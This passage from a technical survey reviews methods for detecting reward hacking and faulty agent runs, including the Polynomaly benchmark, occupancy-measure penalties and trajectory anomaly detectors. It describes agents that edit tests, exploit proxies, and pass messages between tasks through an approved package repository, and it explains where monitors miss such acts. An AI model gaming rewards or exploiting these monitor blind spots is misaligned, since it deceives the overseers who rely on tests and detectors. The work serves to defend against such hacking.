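The labels are uncertain. Three language models voted on whether each run in τ³-bench and ClawsBench broke a policy, and two people checked 30 runs from each benchmark. The people counted five violations in their ClawsBench sample, including the rereading of the document, and the models had found only one of the five. At least one of the 22 false alarms may therefore have been correct.

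Many of the remaining misses would be hard to fix with more logging. In 81 τ³-bench runs, detection would have required working out whether something the agent told the customer came from either the customer or the tools. General-purpose tools are also difficult. A rule can require approval for an exact shell command, but the call record does not show which files the command deleted.

Rules can also permit the channel that an agent misuses. Hua and colleagues discuss an incident in which OpenAI agents used a package repository, provided for downloading software, to exchange messages between separate tasks. A list of approved destinations would not have caught this, because the repository was approved. A rule making the repository read-only for the agents could have, but only if someone had realised in advance that writing to it was a risk.

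## Comparing an agent's choices with a trusted policy

Comparing an agent's choices with a trusted policy also lets a detector check situations for which nobody has written a rule. Polynomaly, the benchmark Pan and colleagues published in 2022, tests whether a program can detect a fall in an agent's true reward from the agent's choices alone. They built it because some of their agents suddenly began to hack their rewards as the agents became more capable.

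### Nine faulty rewards in four simulators

The agents controlled cars on a highway, restrictions in an epidemic, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, or the plane in Riverraid. Pan and colleagues wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for them, with three types of fault. A *misweighted* proxy includes the right goals but gives one of them too much or too little weight. A proxy with an *ontological* fault measures a goal by the wrong quantity, such as average speed instead of commuting time. A proxy with a fault of *scope* covers too small an area, for example the highways but not the local streets.

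| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | Type | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
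| Epidemic | Weight on health too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Weight on smooth movement too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Ontological | Yes | No |

A "no" in this table refers only to the effect of larger networks, so it does not rule out other problems with the proxy. Longer training eventually lowered the true reward with the Riverraid proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement. In a traffic task, finer control over acceleration also lowered the true reward, while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

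The clearest example is a highway where cars join from a ramp. Simulated human drivers control most of the cars, and the agent controls the acceleration of a few others. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy reward is the average speed of all cars. Agents with small networks learn to merge, which slows the highway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stop their car on the ramp and never merge.

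Suppose that 20 cars on the highway drive at 30 metres a second, and that a merging car slows everyone, itself included, to 28. The average speed is then 28. If the car stays on the ramp, 20 cars drive at 30 and one stands still, for an average of about 28.6. The proxy reward, which is the average speed, is therefore higher when the car doesn't merge, even though its passengers never get to work.

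Most of the nine proxies would have passed a quick check for correlation with the true reward. Across 30 runs of each policy they tested, Pan and colleagues usually found a strong positive correlation between the proxy and true rewards, but agents still hacked some of these proxies. The correlation was negative only in the merging task with average speed as the proxy.

### Why earlier models give little warning

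In four of the nine cases, the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively at a certain network size and the true reward dropped sharply. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing.

Developers often predict a new model's behaviour from that of earlier models. This works if the new model does more of what the old ones did. In the highway example, successive small networks would show cars merging, perhaps a little more smoothly each time, and a trend fitted to them would predict even smoother merging. Parking on the ramp is a different strategy that only a sufficiently capable network can find. The small networks would show no partial version of it, so the trend would not predict it.

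The proxy reward also jumps at the transition, so a developer who can't measure the true reward would see what looks like a breakthrough. An unexpected jump in the proxy is therefore a reason to look at some runs, though a real breakthrough would produce the same jump.

These were small networks in simulators, with proxies the researchers chose because they were flawed, so four in nine is not an estimate of how often sudden shifts happen elsewhere. But a company shouldn't conclude that its next coding agent won't tamper with tests just because the last three versions didn't. It can compare the new policy with a trusted one after training and before release, so that it doesn't have to predict the agent's behavior.

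### How the detectors measure distance

The baseline detectors in Polynomaly compute an anomaly score for a whole policy in five steps:

1. Run the unknown policy, 5 times in a traffic task or 32 times in the epidemic.
2. At every tenth step in traffic, or every step in the epidemic, record the probabilities P that the unknown policy gives to its possible next actions.
3. Feed the same state to the trusted policy and record its probabilities Q.
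4. Calculate the distance between P and Q.
5. Take either the mean of all these distances or their range, which is the largest minus the smallest.

The trusted policy never acts in this procedure. It only supplies probabilities for states that the unknown policy has reached.

Pan and colleagues used two measures of distance. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with M, the average of the two:

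JSD(P‖Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a list of separate actions, KL(P‖M) is the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) over all actions i. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. The Hellinger distance, as the paper defines it, is

Hellinger(P, Q) = ½ ∫ (√dP − √dQ)².

The formula uses an integral because acceleration can take any value in a range. For discrete actions, the integral becomes a sum, ½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)². Most textbooks take the square root of this quantity, so their values are larger.

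Suppose for simplicity that a car can only brake, hold its speed or accelerate. In one state the unknown policy gives these actions the probabilities P = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the trusted policy gives them Q = (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). The Hellinger distance is

½ [(√0.7 − √0.1)² + 0 + (√0.1 − √0.7)²] = ½ (0.271 + 0.271) ≈ 0.27.

For the Jensen-Shannon divergence, M = (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), and

KL(P‖M) = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.392 + 0 − 0.139 = 0.253.

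KL(Q‖M) is the same by symmetry, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.25 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Its maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69, and the maximum for this Hellinger distance is 1.

The choice between mean and range can matter more than the choice of formula. A traffic run lasts 270 steps, so the detector samples 27 states. If the policies differ as above in one of those states and agree in the other 26, the range is 0.27 but the mean Hellinger distance is only 0.27 ÷ 27 = 0.01, so a detector that uses the mean can miss a single bad decision. If they differ by 0.27 in all 27 states, the mean is 0.27 and the range is zero, so a detector that uses the range can miss a policy that is equally far from the trusted policy in every sampled state.

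### Results on 74 policies

Pan and colleagues tested three detectors on five tasks with 74 policies in total, 38 of them problematic. Four tasks involve traffic, including one on a highway that narrows from four lanes to one. For each detector, the table below gives the AUROC followed by the maximum F-1 score across all thresholds.

| Task | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger | F-1 from flagging every policy |
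|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, misweighting | 10 (7) | 81.0%, 0.824 | 81.0%, 0.824 | 76.2%, 0.824 | 0.824 |
| Merging, scope | 16 (9) | 74.6%, 0.818 | 74.6%, 0.818 | 57.1%, 0.720 | 0.720 |
| Merging, ontological | 23 (7) | 52.7%, 0.583 | 55.4%, 0.646 | 71.4%, 0.842 | 0.467 |
| Narrowing highway, misweighting | 12 (9) | 88.9%, 0.900 | 88.9%, 0.900 | 74.1%, 0.857 | 0.857 |
| Epidemic, ontological | 13 (6) | 45.2%, 0.706 | 59.5%, 0.750 | 88.1%, 0.923 | 0.632 |

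No detector is best on every task, and each has an AUROC below 60% on at least one. On the epidemic task, the mean Jensen-Shannon detector did slightly worse than chance, while the range detector did well. This may be because the problematic policies differ from the trusted policy mainly in imposing restrictions early, which affects a few days out of 200.

The last column, which is not in the paper, shows that some of the F-1 scores are much less impressive than they look. A detector that flags every policy has a detection rate of 1, and its precision equals the base rate b. Its F-1 score is therefore

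2 × b × 1 ÷ (b + 1).

In the first task b = 7/10, and flagging everything gives an F-1 of 1.4 ÷ 1.7 = 0.824. All three detectors have exactly this score. The same calculation gives 0.720 for b = 9/16 and 0.857 for b = 9/12, which are the range detector's scores on those two tasks. So in 5 of the 15 results, no threshold achieved a better F-1 than flagging everything. The AUROC is the better guide here because flagging everything does not raise it.

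The AUROCs come from very few policies, though. The first task has 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of one problematic and one acceptable policy, so the difference between 81.0% and 76.2% is a single pair. A larger test in *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) gives some idea of the uncertainty. It checks whether developers have trained a language model on private documents that they had agreed not to use. With 50 compliant and 50 violating models, its AUROC on one dataset was 0.756, with a 90% interval from 0.665 to 0.842. The intervals for groups of 10 to 23 policies would generally be wider.

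Polynomaly may also be easier than real use. One author labelled the policies by comparing their true rewards, and the benchmark leaves out policies with ambiguous labels. A company would have to score those too. It would also have to choose between mean and range before knowing which policies were bad, and the table gives little basis for that choice.

The merging task with average speed as the proxy is the most worrying result. The change is sudden and obvious to anyone watching, yet both mean-based detectors did barely better than chance. A trusted policy that never parks on the ramp may respond arbitrarily to the states a parked car keeps producing, which could explain the result. The trusted policy for this task also had only one hidden layer of four units, so some acceptable policies probably differed from it a great deal.

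### Small differences that add up

A detector can miss a serious change even if it measures action probabilities perfectly. Suppose a trusted policy and a new agent are identical except that, at each step of a 200-step run, the policy has a 0.01% chance of overwriting a test file and the agent has a 1% chance. The Hellinger distance between them is about 0.004 at each step until the file is overwritten and zero afterwards, so both its mean and its range over the run are tiny. But about 2% of the trusted policy's runs end with an overwritten test, compared with 87% of the new agent's.

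The difference is clear if the detector compares the states the policies visit. About 1% of the trusted policy's steps come after an edit, compared with 57% of the new agent's. Applying the same Hellinger formula to these shares gives 0.27, as large as the distance between the car that brakes and the car that accelerates.

A policy's *occupancy measure* is the general version of these shares. It gives the proportion of time that the policy spends taking action a in state s:

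μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) E_π [Σ γᵗ 1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a}].

The sum runs over time steps t. The indicator 1{...} is 1 when the policy is in state s and takes action a at that step, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. A policy's average reward is the sum of μ_π(s, a) × R(s, a) over all states and actions, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same true reward, even if nobody can write down that reward.

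*Correlated Proxies* uses the blood-glucose simulator to illustrate the problem. In its version, the true reward is patient health and the proxy emphasises the cost of insulin, roughly the reverse of the 2022 study's setup. The agent gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each decision. Its action probabilities stay close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

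The paper also proves that this can happen with a broad family of action distance measures, including both of Polynomaly's. In the proof, the new policy is twice as likely as the base policy to leave a good state for a permanent bad one. As γ approaches 1 and the future counts for more, the action distance shrinks towards zero, but the loss of true reward does not. No fixed threshold on action distance is therefore safe in every environment, though the proof relies on a constructed worst case and doesn't show that small action distances usually come with large harms.

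Occupancy measures allow a guarantee of sorts. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the base policy, and express gains over the base policy in standard deviations. If the new policy does nothing that the base policy never does, then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)],

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures, calculated as the average of μ_π/μ_base − 1 over the new policy's own behaviour. With r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9, the true reward must rise by at least (0.9 − 0.6) ÷ 0.8, or about 0.38. With χ² = 4 the lower bound falls to −0.38, and the true reward may have gone down.

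The guarantee disappears when an agent does something the reference policy never does, because χ² is then infinite. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train agents against the worst true reward consistent with the correlation, and find that this reward can be arbitrarily bad for such behaviour. Likewise, a detector that flags entirely new behaviour can't establish how bad that behaviour is.

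Measuring occupancy is also harder than comparing action probabilities. *Correlated Proxies* trains a second network, a discriminator, to tell the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's, and uses its output to estimate how much more often the new policy visits each state and takes each action than the base policy does. This requires many runs from both policies, and errors in the discriminator make the measured distance inaccurate.

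It takes much less work to check what an agent has used up by the time it reaches a given state. *Learning Retrospective Knowledge with Reverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Veeriah and Whiteson, 2020) gives the example of a small drone that flies between four locations, one of which has a charger. If its owner finds it at a location with much less battery than it usually has there, something has probably gone wrong on the way. The drone needs to store only its current battery level, not its whole history. The company could similarly check how many steps an agent had taken when all the tests first passed. If the number is suspiciously low, the agent might have edited the tests.

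### Evidence from training with a distance penalty

The best evidence that occupancy is the better measure comes from attempts to prevent reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* trained agents on a faulty proxy reward minus a penalty for distance from a base policy. It used four simulators, three of them from Pan and colleagues. In the fourth, a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler, which makes every tomato appear watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs; higher is better.

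| Simulator | Base policy | No penalty | Best action-distance penalty | Best occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Both kinds of penalty prevented the disasters in the "no penalty" column. In the epidemic and glucose simulators, the action-distance penalty did so mainly by keeping the agent about as good as the base policy, while the occupancy penalty left room for the agent to improve on that policy. The occupancy penalty's advantage in traffic was small, and a version that counted states but not actions did worse there than the action-distance penalty. These figures are for the most successful version and strength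 of each penalty, and a developer would need access to the true reward to select them this way.

More recent work is less encouraging. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) trained three policies in each of four small grid worlds: a safe one, one that hacked the reward, and one that learned from the true reward. They checked whether any strength of occupancy penalty would rank the policy trained on the true reward above the other two. They repeated this for ten training runs, two ways of adding randomness to the policies and two distance measures. In 9 of the 16 combinations of grid world, randomness and measure, no strength worked in any of the ten runs. These included all four combinations for a grid world where a switch inflates the reward for collecting rocks.

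This is a more serious problem for the penalty than for a detector. Suppose the safe policy, which serves as the reference, earns a proxy reward of 10, a good policy earns 12 and a hacking policy earns 30. The good policy is at distance 1 from the safe one, and the hacking policy is at distance 4. The good policy beats the safe one only if the penalty per unit of distance is below 2, and beats the hacking policy only if the penalty is above 6. No penalty meets both conditions, but a detector that used only distance would still correctly rank the hacking policy as the most unusual. The result shows that large rewards can overwhelm a penalty, but it doesn't show how often hacking policies are farther from the reference than good ones.

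Opryshko and colleagues instead propose comparing the consequences of training on an example. When an example brings a surprising reward, their method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the example and one without. It scores both using the agent's current estimate of future reward and discards the example if the copy trained on it scores lower. The method needs no trusted policy, but it still needs a known-good reference in the form of an initial set of examples free of hacking. It performed nearly as well as training on the true reward in the four grid worlds and three robot-control tasks. It became less reliable when the researchers changed the look of one grid world by raising the number of supervisors from one to ten. Training two copies for every surprising example would also take a great deal of compute for a large language model.

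### When the actions are text

A language model's possible actions are all the texts it could write, which are too many to list, but it gives a probability to every possible next token. A detector can therefore run the trusted model over the new model's transcript and compare the two models' probabilities one token at a time. If the models share a vocabulary of tokens, this takes fairly little compute, since the trusted model doesn't have to write anything.

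When a model gives a single reply to a prompt, the prompt is the state and the whole reply is the action. *Correlated Proxies* shows that the action and occupancy distances are then equal, because the new model can't influence which prompts it receives. With the KL divergence, they are also equal if each token counts as a separate action, as long as one sums the distances over the text. Summing makes a large difference for the agent with the 1% chance of overwriting a test, where each step contributes less than 0.04 nats but the total over a run is about 3 nats.

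According to the paper, the two distances should diverge for agents that hold long conversations or use tools. Whether they do depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the entire transcript, the randomness in the tools' output cancels out and the KL distances remain equal. If the state is the condition of the files, many different transcripts lead to the same state, and the distances can differ greatly. The second definition is more useful for the billing company, which cares whether the tests are intact rather than how the agent phrased its commands.

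Phrasing distorts token-level distances. Two models that make the same repair may explain it in different words and read the files in a different order, which adds up to a large distance over a long run. But editing the test file instead of the invoice code may differ from an honest repair by only a few tokens in a file name. If five tokens out of 50,000 each have a Hellinger distance of 0.27 and the rest have none, the mean is 0.00003. Using the range instead of the mean would help, but harmless word choices can produce equally large differences at single tokens.

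Developers already use distance from a reference in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict which replies people prefer, and the language model trains on its scores. The usual objective is

average reward − β × KL(π‖π_ref),

where π_ref is typically the model before this stage of training and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model was trained, because hacking gets worse as it drifts away. KL is a rather lenient measure for this purpose. If the new model produces some text 100 times as often as the reference, its contribution to KL grows with ln 100, or 4.6, whereas its contribution to the chi-squared divergence grows with 100 itself. In *Correlated Proxies*, the chi-squared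 penalty gave a slightly higher true reward than the KL penalty (16.94 against 16.81) and more consistent results, although the "true" reward there was only a larger reward model.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that staying close to a weak reference limits how good the new model can become, while a smaller β gives it more room to exploit the proxy. Some developers have dropped the penalty altogether, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system for models that reason at length, removes it, arguing that such models move far from their starting point anyway. To avoid reward hacking, it rewards correct final answers instead of using a reward model. This removes one source of hacking, but an agent may still tamper with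 the automatic check of its results, as the billing agent did.

A developer who drops the penalty can still record the distance and use it as an alarm. But if successful training moves every model far from the reference, a large total distance is normal and is only weak evidence of hacking. This is the strongest reason to doubt that Polynomaly's approach applies directly to current reasoning models.

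*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a distance intended to respond more specifically to reward hacking. It represents each reply as a list of numbers taken from inside the reward model, then calculates the reply's Mahalanobis distance from the replies the model gave before reinforcement learning. This distance measures how far a point lies from the average, relative to the usual spread in each direction. If the original replies roughly follow a bell curve, a standard statistical test can identify which new replies are outliers. The method excludes most differences in wording that the reward model ignores. The paper treats more outliers as a sign of more severe hacking, although some of them may be improvements.

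*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures change in the model's weights instead of its behaviour. It reports that the main directions in which training moves the weights change substantially more in runs with reward hacking than in clean ones. Restricting training to the directions found in a clean run delayed the hacking in experiments on mathematical reasoning. A developer could watch for such a change during training without reading any transcripts, but the change would not show which of the model's actions to review.

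## Scoring single agent runs against normal runs

Most companies have no trusted policy to query for open-ended work, but the billing company has recordings of its 500 accepted repairs. A detector has to learn from these recordings what normal runs look like, then measure how far a new run differs from them.

### From a recording to a score

Scoring begins with a log of each step, usually the agent's written reasoning, the command it ran and the output. Later stages cannot recover anything the log leaves out. In a small test, *BenchShield* (2026) gave a language model the task, the agent's run and the result, and asked whether the run was a reward hack. The model was right 36% of the time. It missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the acceptable runs. It had not seen the source code of the grading program or the record of how the agent earned its reward, which can show whether an attempted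 hack worked.

An embedding model then turns the text of each step into a vector, a list of numbers, so that steps with similar meanings get similar vectors. The developers use these vectors to fit a model of normal runs. The simplest version stores the average vector of the accepted runs and the usual spread around it, while more elaborate ones learn which steps tend to follow which. A new run's anomaly score measures how far it deviates from this model. If the detector scores each step separately, the reviewer can start reading at the steps with the highest scores.

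### How averaging hides one bad step

Averaging the vectors of all the steps in a run makes it easy to compare runs of different lengths, but it can hide a single unusual step. Suppose every ordinary step has the vector (1, 0) and a cheating edit to a test has the vector (0, 1). The distance between them is √2, or about 1.41. A run with 19 ordinary steps and one such edit has the average (0.95, 0.05), which is only 0.07 from (1, 0). If the averages of harmless runs typically differ by 0.1, because some agents read more documentation than others, the cheating run looks more normal than most harmless runs.

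One bad step moves the average less in a longer run, as with the mean action distance in Polynomaly. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduces HackBench, a set of 169 runs with reward hacking. The median run has 264 commands, and the median number of hacking commands is one. One hacking command in a run of that length would move the average by about 0.005.

Scoring a run by its most unusual step avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely on long runs. If each harmless step has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless run of 20 steps triggers an alarm 18% of the time and one of 264 steps 93% of the time. To reduce the rate for 264-step runs to 10%, the developers would have to set the threshold so high that only about one harmless step in 2,500 exceeds it.

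Averaging also discards the order of the steps. An agent that writes a test and then the code to satisfy it may have the same average as one that writes the code first and then changes the test to match it.

### Three attempts at Trajectory Guard

In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) started with averages and ended with a model of the whole sequence. The training data were 5,752 good runs from two collections, one of lists of plain-language commands for businesses such as banks and telecoms companies, and one of structured tool calls. To create anomalies for testing, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into runs kept out of training. In one telecoms example, the agent checks roaming charges, adds international calling, upgrades a phone and transfers a landline number. GPT-5 added a search for new applications and a check for tower maintenance.

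The first attempt averaged the step vectors and applied three standard outlier detectors, which had F1 scores of 0.69, 0.55 and 0.53. Since 836 of the 1,836 test runs were anomalous, flagging every run would have scored about 0.63, higher than two of the three detectors. Advani blames the averaging, which is probably only part of the explanation. In the telecoms example, two of the six steps are wrong, which should move the average a good deal. A check for tower maintenance is also normal for a telecoms agent, and is odd here only because the customer didn't ask for it.

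Advani therefore trained an embedding model to produce similar vectors for a task and its own run, and dissimilar vectors for a task and some other run. This raised F1 to about 0.82, but the model transferred badly between the two run formats and still did not use the order of the steps.

The final version has two networks. One turns the task description into 128 numbers. The other reads the run step by step, compresses it into 128 numbers and then tries to rebuild the original step vectors from them. Training minimises

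L = L_match + 0.5 × L_rebuild,

where L_rebuild is the average squared error in the rebuilt steps and

L_match = max(0, d(task, own run) − d(task, other run) + 1).

Here d is the distance between two vectors. If a task is 0.4 from its own run, L_match is 0.5 when another task's run is 0.9 away and zero when that run is at least 1.4 away. A new run can therefore stand out because it doesn't suit its task, or because the network, which learned to rebuild only good runs, rebuilds it badly.

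This version reached an F1 of 0.92 on the synthetic anomalies. On a separate validation set, matching alone scored 0.82, rebuilding alone 0.75 and the combination 0.92. The detector's F1 fell from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of eleven or more. A run with 264 commands is far outside this range.

Trajectory Guard needs 32 milliseconds per run on a graphics processor, compared with 557 milliseconds for the fastest judge that Advani tested. It was not more accurate than the best judge, Gemini Flash 1.5, which scored 0.95. The speed would hardly matter to the billing company, since a judge taking 0.6 seconds per run could check 3,000 runs in half an hour. Speed matters more to a developer with hundreds of millions of runs, or when a check must finish before the agent's next action.

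Advani also tested the detector on runs from two sources it had not trained on. It flagged 86% of 3,802 anomalous runs from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 92% of 184 runs from Who&When, a collection of failures in multi-agent systems. Neither set included acceptable runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The detector may have flagged many of these runs only because they looked unfamiliar.

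### Scoring every step

Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, dispense with averages over the run. Their detector, OAT, learns from about 100 successful runs how the step vectors usually change between the start of a task and its end. The score of step t is

e_t = ‖h_t − ĥ_t‖²,

the squared distance between the step's actual vector h_t and the vector ĥ_t that the network expects at that point.

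They tested OAT on 88 failed runs in which people had marked the steps that contributed to the failure. OAT found those steps with an F1 of 0.435, while GPT-5 scored 0.181 when asked to name them. GPT-5 is a weak comparison because picking one step at random scored 0.255. An isolation forest, one of the standard outlier detectors that failed on Advani's averages, reached 0.411 when it scored each step separately. The data and task differed from Advani's, but this suggests that scoring steps separately matters more than modelling their sequence.

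OAT helps people debug runs they already know have failed. At the threshold that produced the 0.435, it flags about one in five steps of a successful run, or four steps in a run of 20. That rate is acceptable for someone looking for the cause of a known failure but useless for deciding which of 3,000 runs to open.

Some detectors may get their scores from something trivial, such as the number of steps in a run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied 660 runs of a customer-service agent on τ-bench, an earlier version of the τ³-bench described above. Only 64 runs succeeded, and in most of the others the agent gave up without any error message. Counting the steps separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 71.6%, while comparing the text of each run with that of successful runs reached only 55.1%.

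The text detector scored 80.5% in an earlier test where GPT-4o played the customer. When a different model played the customer and the agent's settings stayed the same, the detector scored 54.7%. Much of its earlier score therefore depended on the customer's side of the conversation. Step count was also unreliable, with an AUROC of 76.9% for the airline and 58.5% for the shop. A company that buys a detector should at least check that it does better than counting steps.

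### Finding the first wrong step

Liu and colleagues write TrajAD's task as f: T → (c, l), where T is a run, c is its label ("normal" or "anomaly"), and l is the number of the first wrong step. Their anomalies include the inefficient runs discussed earlier, task failures caused by bad reasoning or a bad action, and "unwarranted continuation", where the agent carries on although the task is impossible or already finished.

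The researchers made all 31,742 anomalous runs with a method they call "perturb-and-complete". They took a good run and changed one step, for example by giving a tool an invalid input. A language model then wrote the rest of the run as if the agent had continued from the mistake. The researchers therefore knew where each error was without having to search for it. They paired each anomalous run with its original.

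Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to read a run and output the verdict and the faulty step. The resulting model, TrajAD, was trained on labelled anomalies as well as normal runs, so it is a supervised classifier rather than an anomaly detector in the sense used here. It learned three kinds of fault, and its training doesn't ensure that it would flag others.

| Model | Macro F1 for detection | Correct step and fault |
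|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 30.7% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-4B before fine-tuning | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| TrajAD | 81.8% | 53.8% |

The gain in locating errors is large, but every model in the comparison is small, and a leading model might have done much better. TrajAD may also have learned to recognise the writing of the model that completed the anomalous runs. In a test on simulated household tasks, a version trained only on the other four domains detected anomalies almost as well as the full version (83.1% against 83.8%) but located fewer of them (38.3% against 52.5%). This is good evidence that TrajAD learned more than the details of particular tasks, but if the same model completed the runs in every domain, TrajAD could still have been relying on writing style.

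In the last column of the table, an answer counts as correct only if the step number is right and the description of the fault roughly matches the true one. Liu and colleagues added the second condition because models could score about 71.5% on step numbers alone, often without identifying the fault. Naagarajan and Streif found that on three of their sets of failed runs, even always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. By convention, if an agent gave up, the point where it did so was labeled the faulty step. Only 66 of 596 failures contained an action that made success impossible.

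Real errors near the start of a run are especially hard to find. *TrajAudit* (2026), which diagnoses failed coding runs, found 54% to 57% of the errors that occurred in the middle of a run but only 19% to 26% of those in the first fifth. After an early mistake, the agent follows its flawed plan consistently, so there is no visible change from good work to bad.

Liu and colleagues want to locate the first wrong step so that an agent can recover without starting again. TrajAD would check the run at regular intervals, and if it found that the first error was in step 9, software would restore the state after step 8 and let the agent retry. Their experiments measured detection and location, not recovery. If the detector names step 12 when the fault is in step 9, the retry starts from work that is already wrong. Restoring files also can't undo an email the agent has sent. And an agent that edited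 a test because its training rewarded passing tests may well edit it again when it retries.

### Showing a judge several runs

In contrastive judging, a judge reads several runs side by side and reports which ones stand out, so the method needs no vectors. Deshpande and colleagues tested it on groups of one, five and ten runs from TRACE, their benchmark of synthetic coding runs. Claude Opus 4.5 benefited most from larger groups. When it judged runs one at a time, it flagged only those that looked very bad, so it raised no false alarms but missed most hacks. In groups of ten, its macro F1 was 34 percentage points higher.

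The harmless runs may help by showing the judge what ordinary work looks like. However, each synthetic run has its own invented scenario, so a group contains different tasks rather than ten attempts at the same one. The published instructions also ask the judge to compare several runs and find the outliers. If the judge received the same instructions with only one run, it had nothing to compare, and GPT-5.2's 45% score on single runs may understate how well a judge can do on them.

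Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *RH-Detect*. They gave six inexpensive models instructions written for single runs and tested them on 5,021 items from six sources. The best model had an AUROC of 96%. Four of the strongest were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on TRACE and MALT, the two sources with long runs of tool use, than on the other four. Judging from the overall figures, the two best models were still right about 80% to 85% of the time on those two sources. Accuracy and macro F1 are different measures, but single-run judging seems considerably better than the 45% macro F1 suggests.

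The billing company could use contrastive judging with a proper reference by showing the judge each new repair beside nine accepted ones. This should work better than using a random mixture of tasks, though Deshpande and colleagues did not test it. The main obstacle is the length of the runs. The researchers stopped at ten runs because several models could process no more than 200,000 tokens at once. Only three runs of 65,000 tokens would fit within that limit, and a typical HackBench run, at over a million characters, would not fit at all.

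Some hacks were hard to detect even with comparison. The judges were fairly good at spotting mechanical tricks such as altered tests, but much worse when they had to understand the task's purpose, for example to notice that an agent had exploited leaked information. They also tended to pass a hack if the user in the transcript had accepted the result or the agent had openly described what it was doing.

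### Ordinary errors and cheating

Whether any of this would catch the billing agent depends on what kind of bad run the researchers used.

| Study | Bad runs | Origin | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani, main test | 836 | GPT-5 inserted wrong steps | Errors |
| Liu and colleagues, TrajAD | 31,742 | A model continued runs from an inserted fault | Errors |
| Yeh and colleagues, main test | 88 | Natural | Errors |
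| Naagarajan and Streif, τ-bench | 596 | Natural | Mostly giving up |
| Deshpande and colleagues | 268 | Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them | Reward hacking |
| *Aligning Autoresearch* | 169 | 41 natural, 128 with inserted hacks | Reward hacking |

None of the detectors built only from good runs (Advani; Yeh and colleagues; Naagarajan and Streif) was tested on agents that cheated of their own accord. This is a serious gap, because cheating can look unlike incompetence. An incompetent agent repeats itself, ignores error messages, takes irrelevant steps or gives up. Advani told GPT-5 to make the inserted steps logically inconsistent with the rest of the run, but the billing agent's edit to the test is entirely consistent with the goal of making all the tests pass.

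Yeh et al. and Naagarajan and Streif could also identify successful runs from a benchmark's own checks. If the billing company selected runs by its tests, it would let runs with test edits into the reference, as discussed earlier.

Natural errors are harder to detect than manufactured ones. Some of the TrajAD researchers later collected 31,264 real runs of an agent called OpenClaw (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *OpenClawBench*). They found that 9.3% of the runs that completed their task still contained a fault in the process, such as ignoring an error or writing to an outside system without enough evidence. General-purpose models flagged 42% to 50% of runs in a test set where only 14.8% were faulty. A model fine-tuned on labelled examples flagged 18.2% and caught 81% of the faulty ones, so about a third of its alarms were false. Another model wrote most of the labels, which agreed with human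 verdicts on 93% of a sample of 300. The faults include some risky shortcuts but are mostly carelessness rather than cheating.

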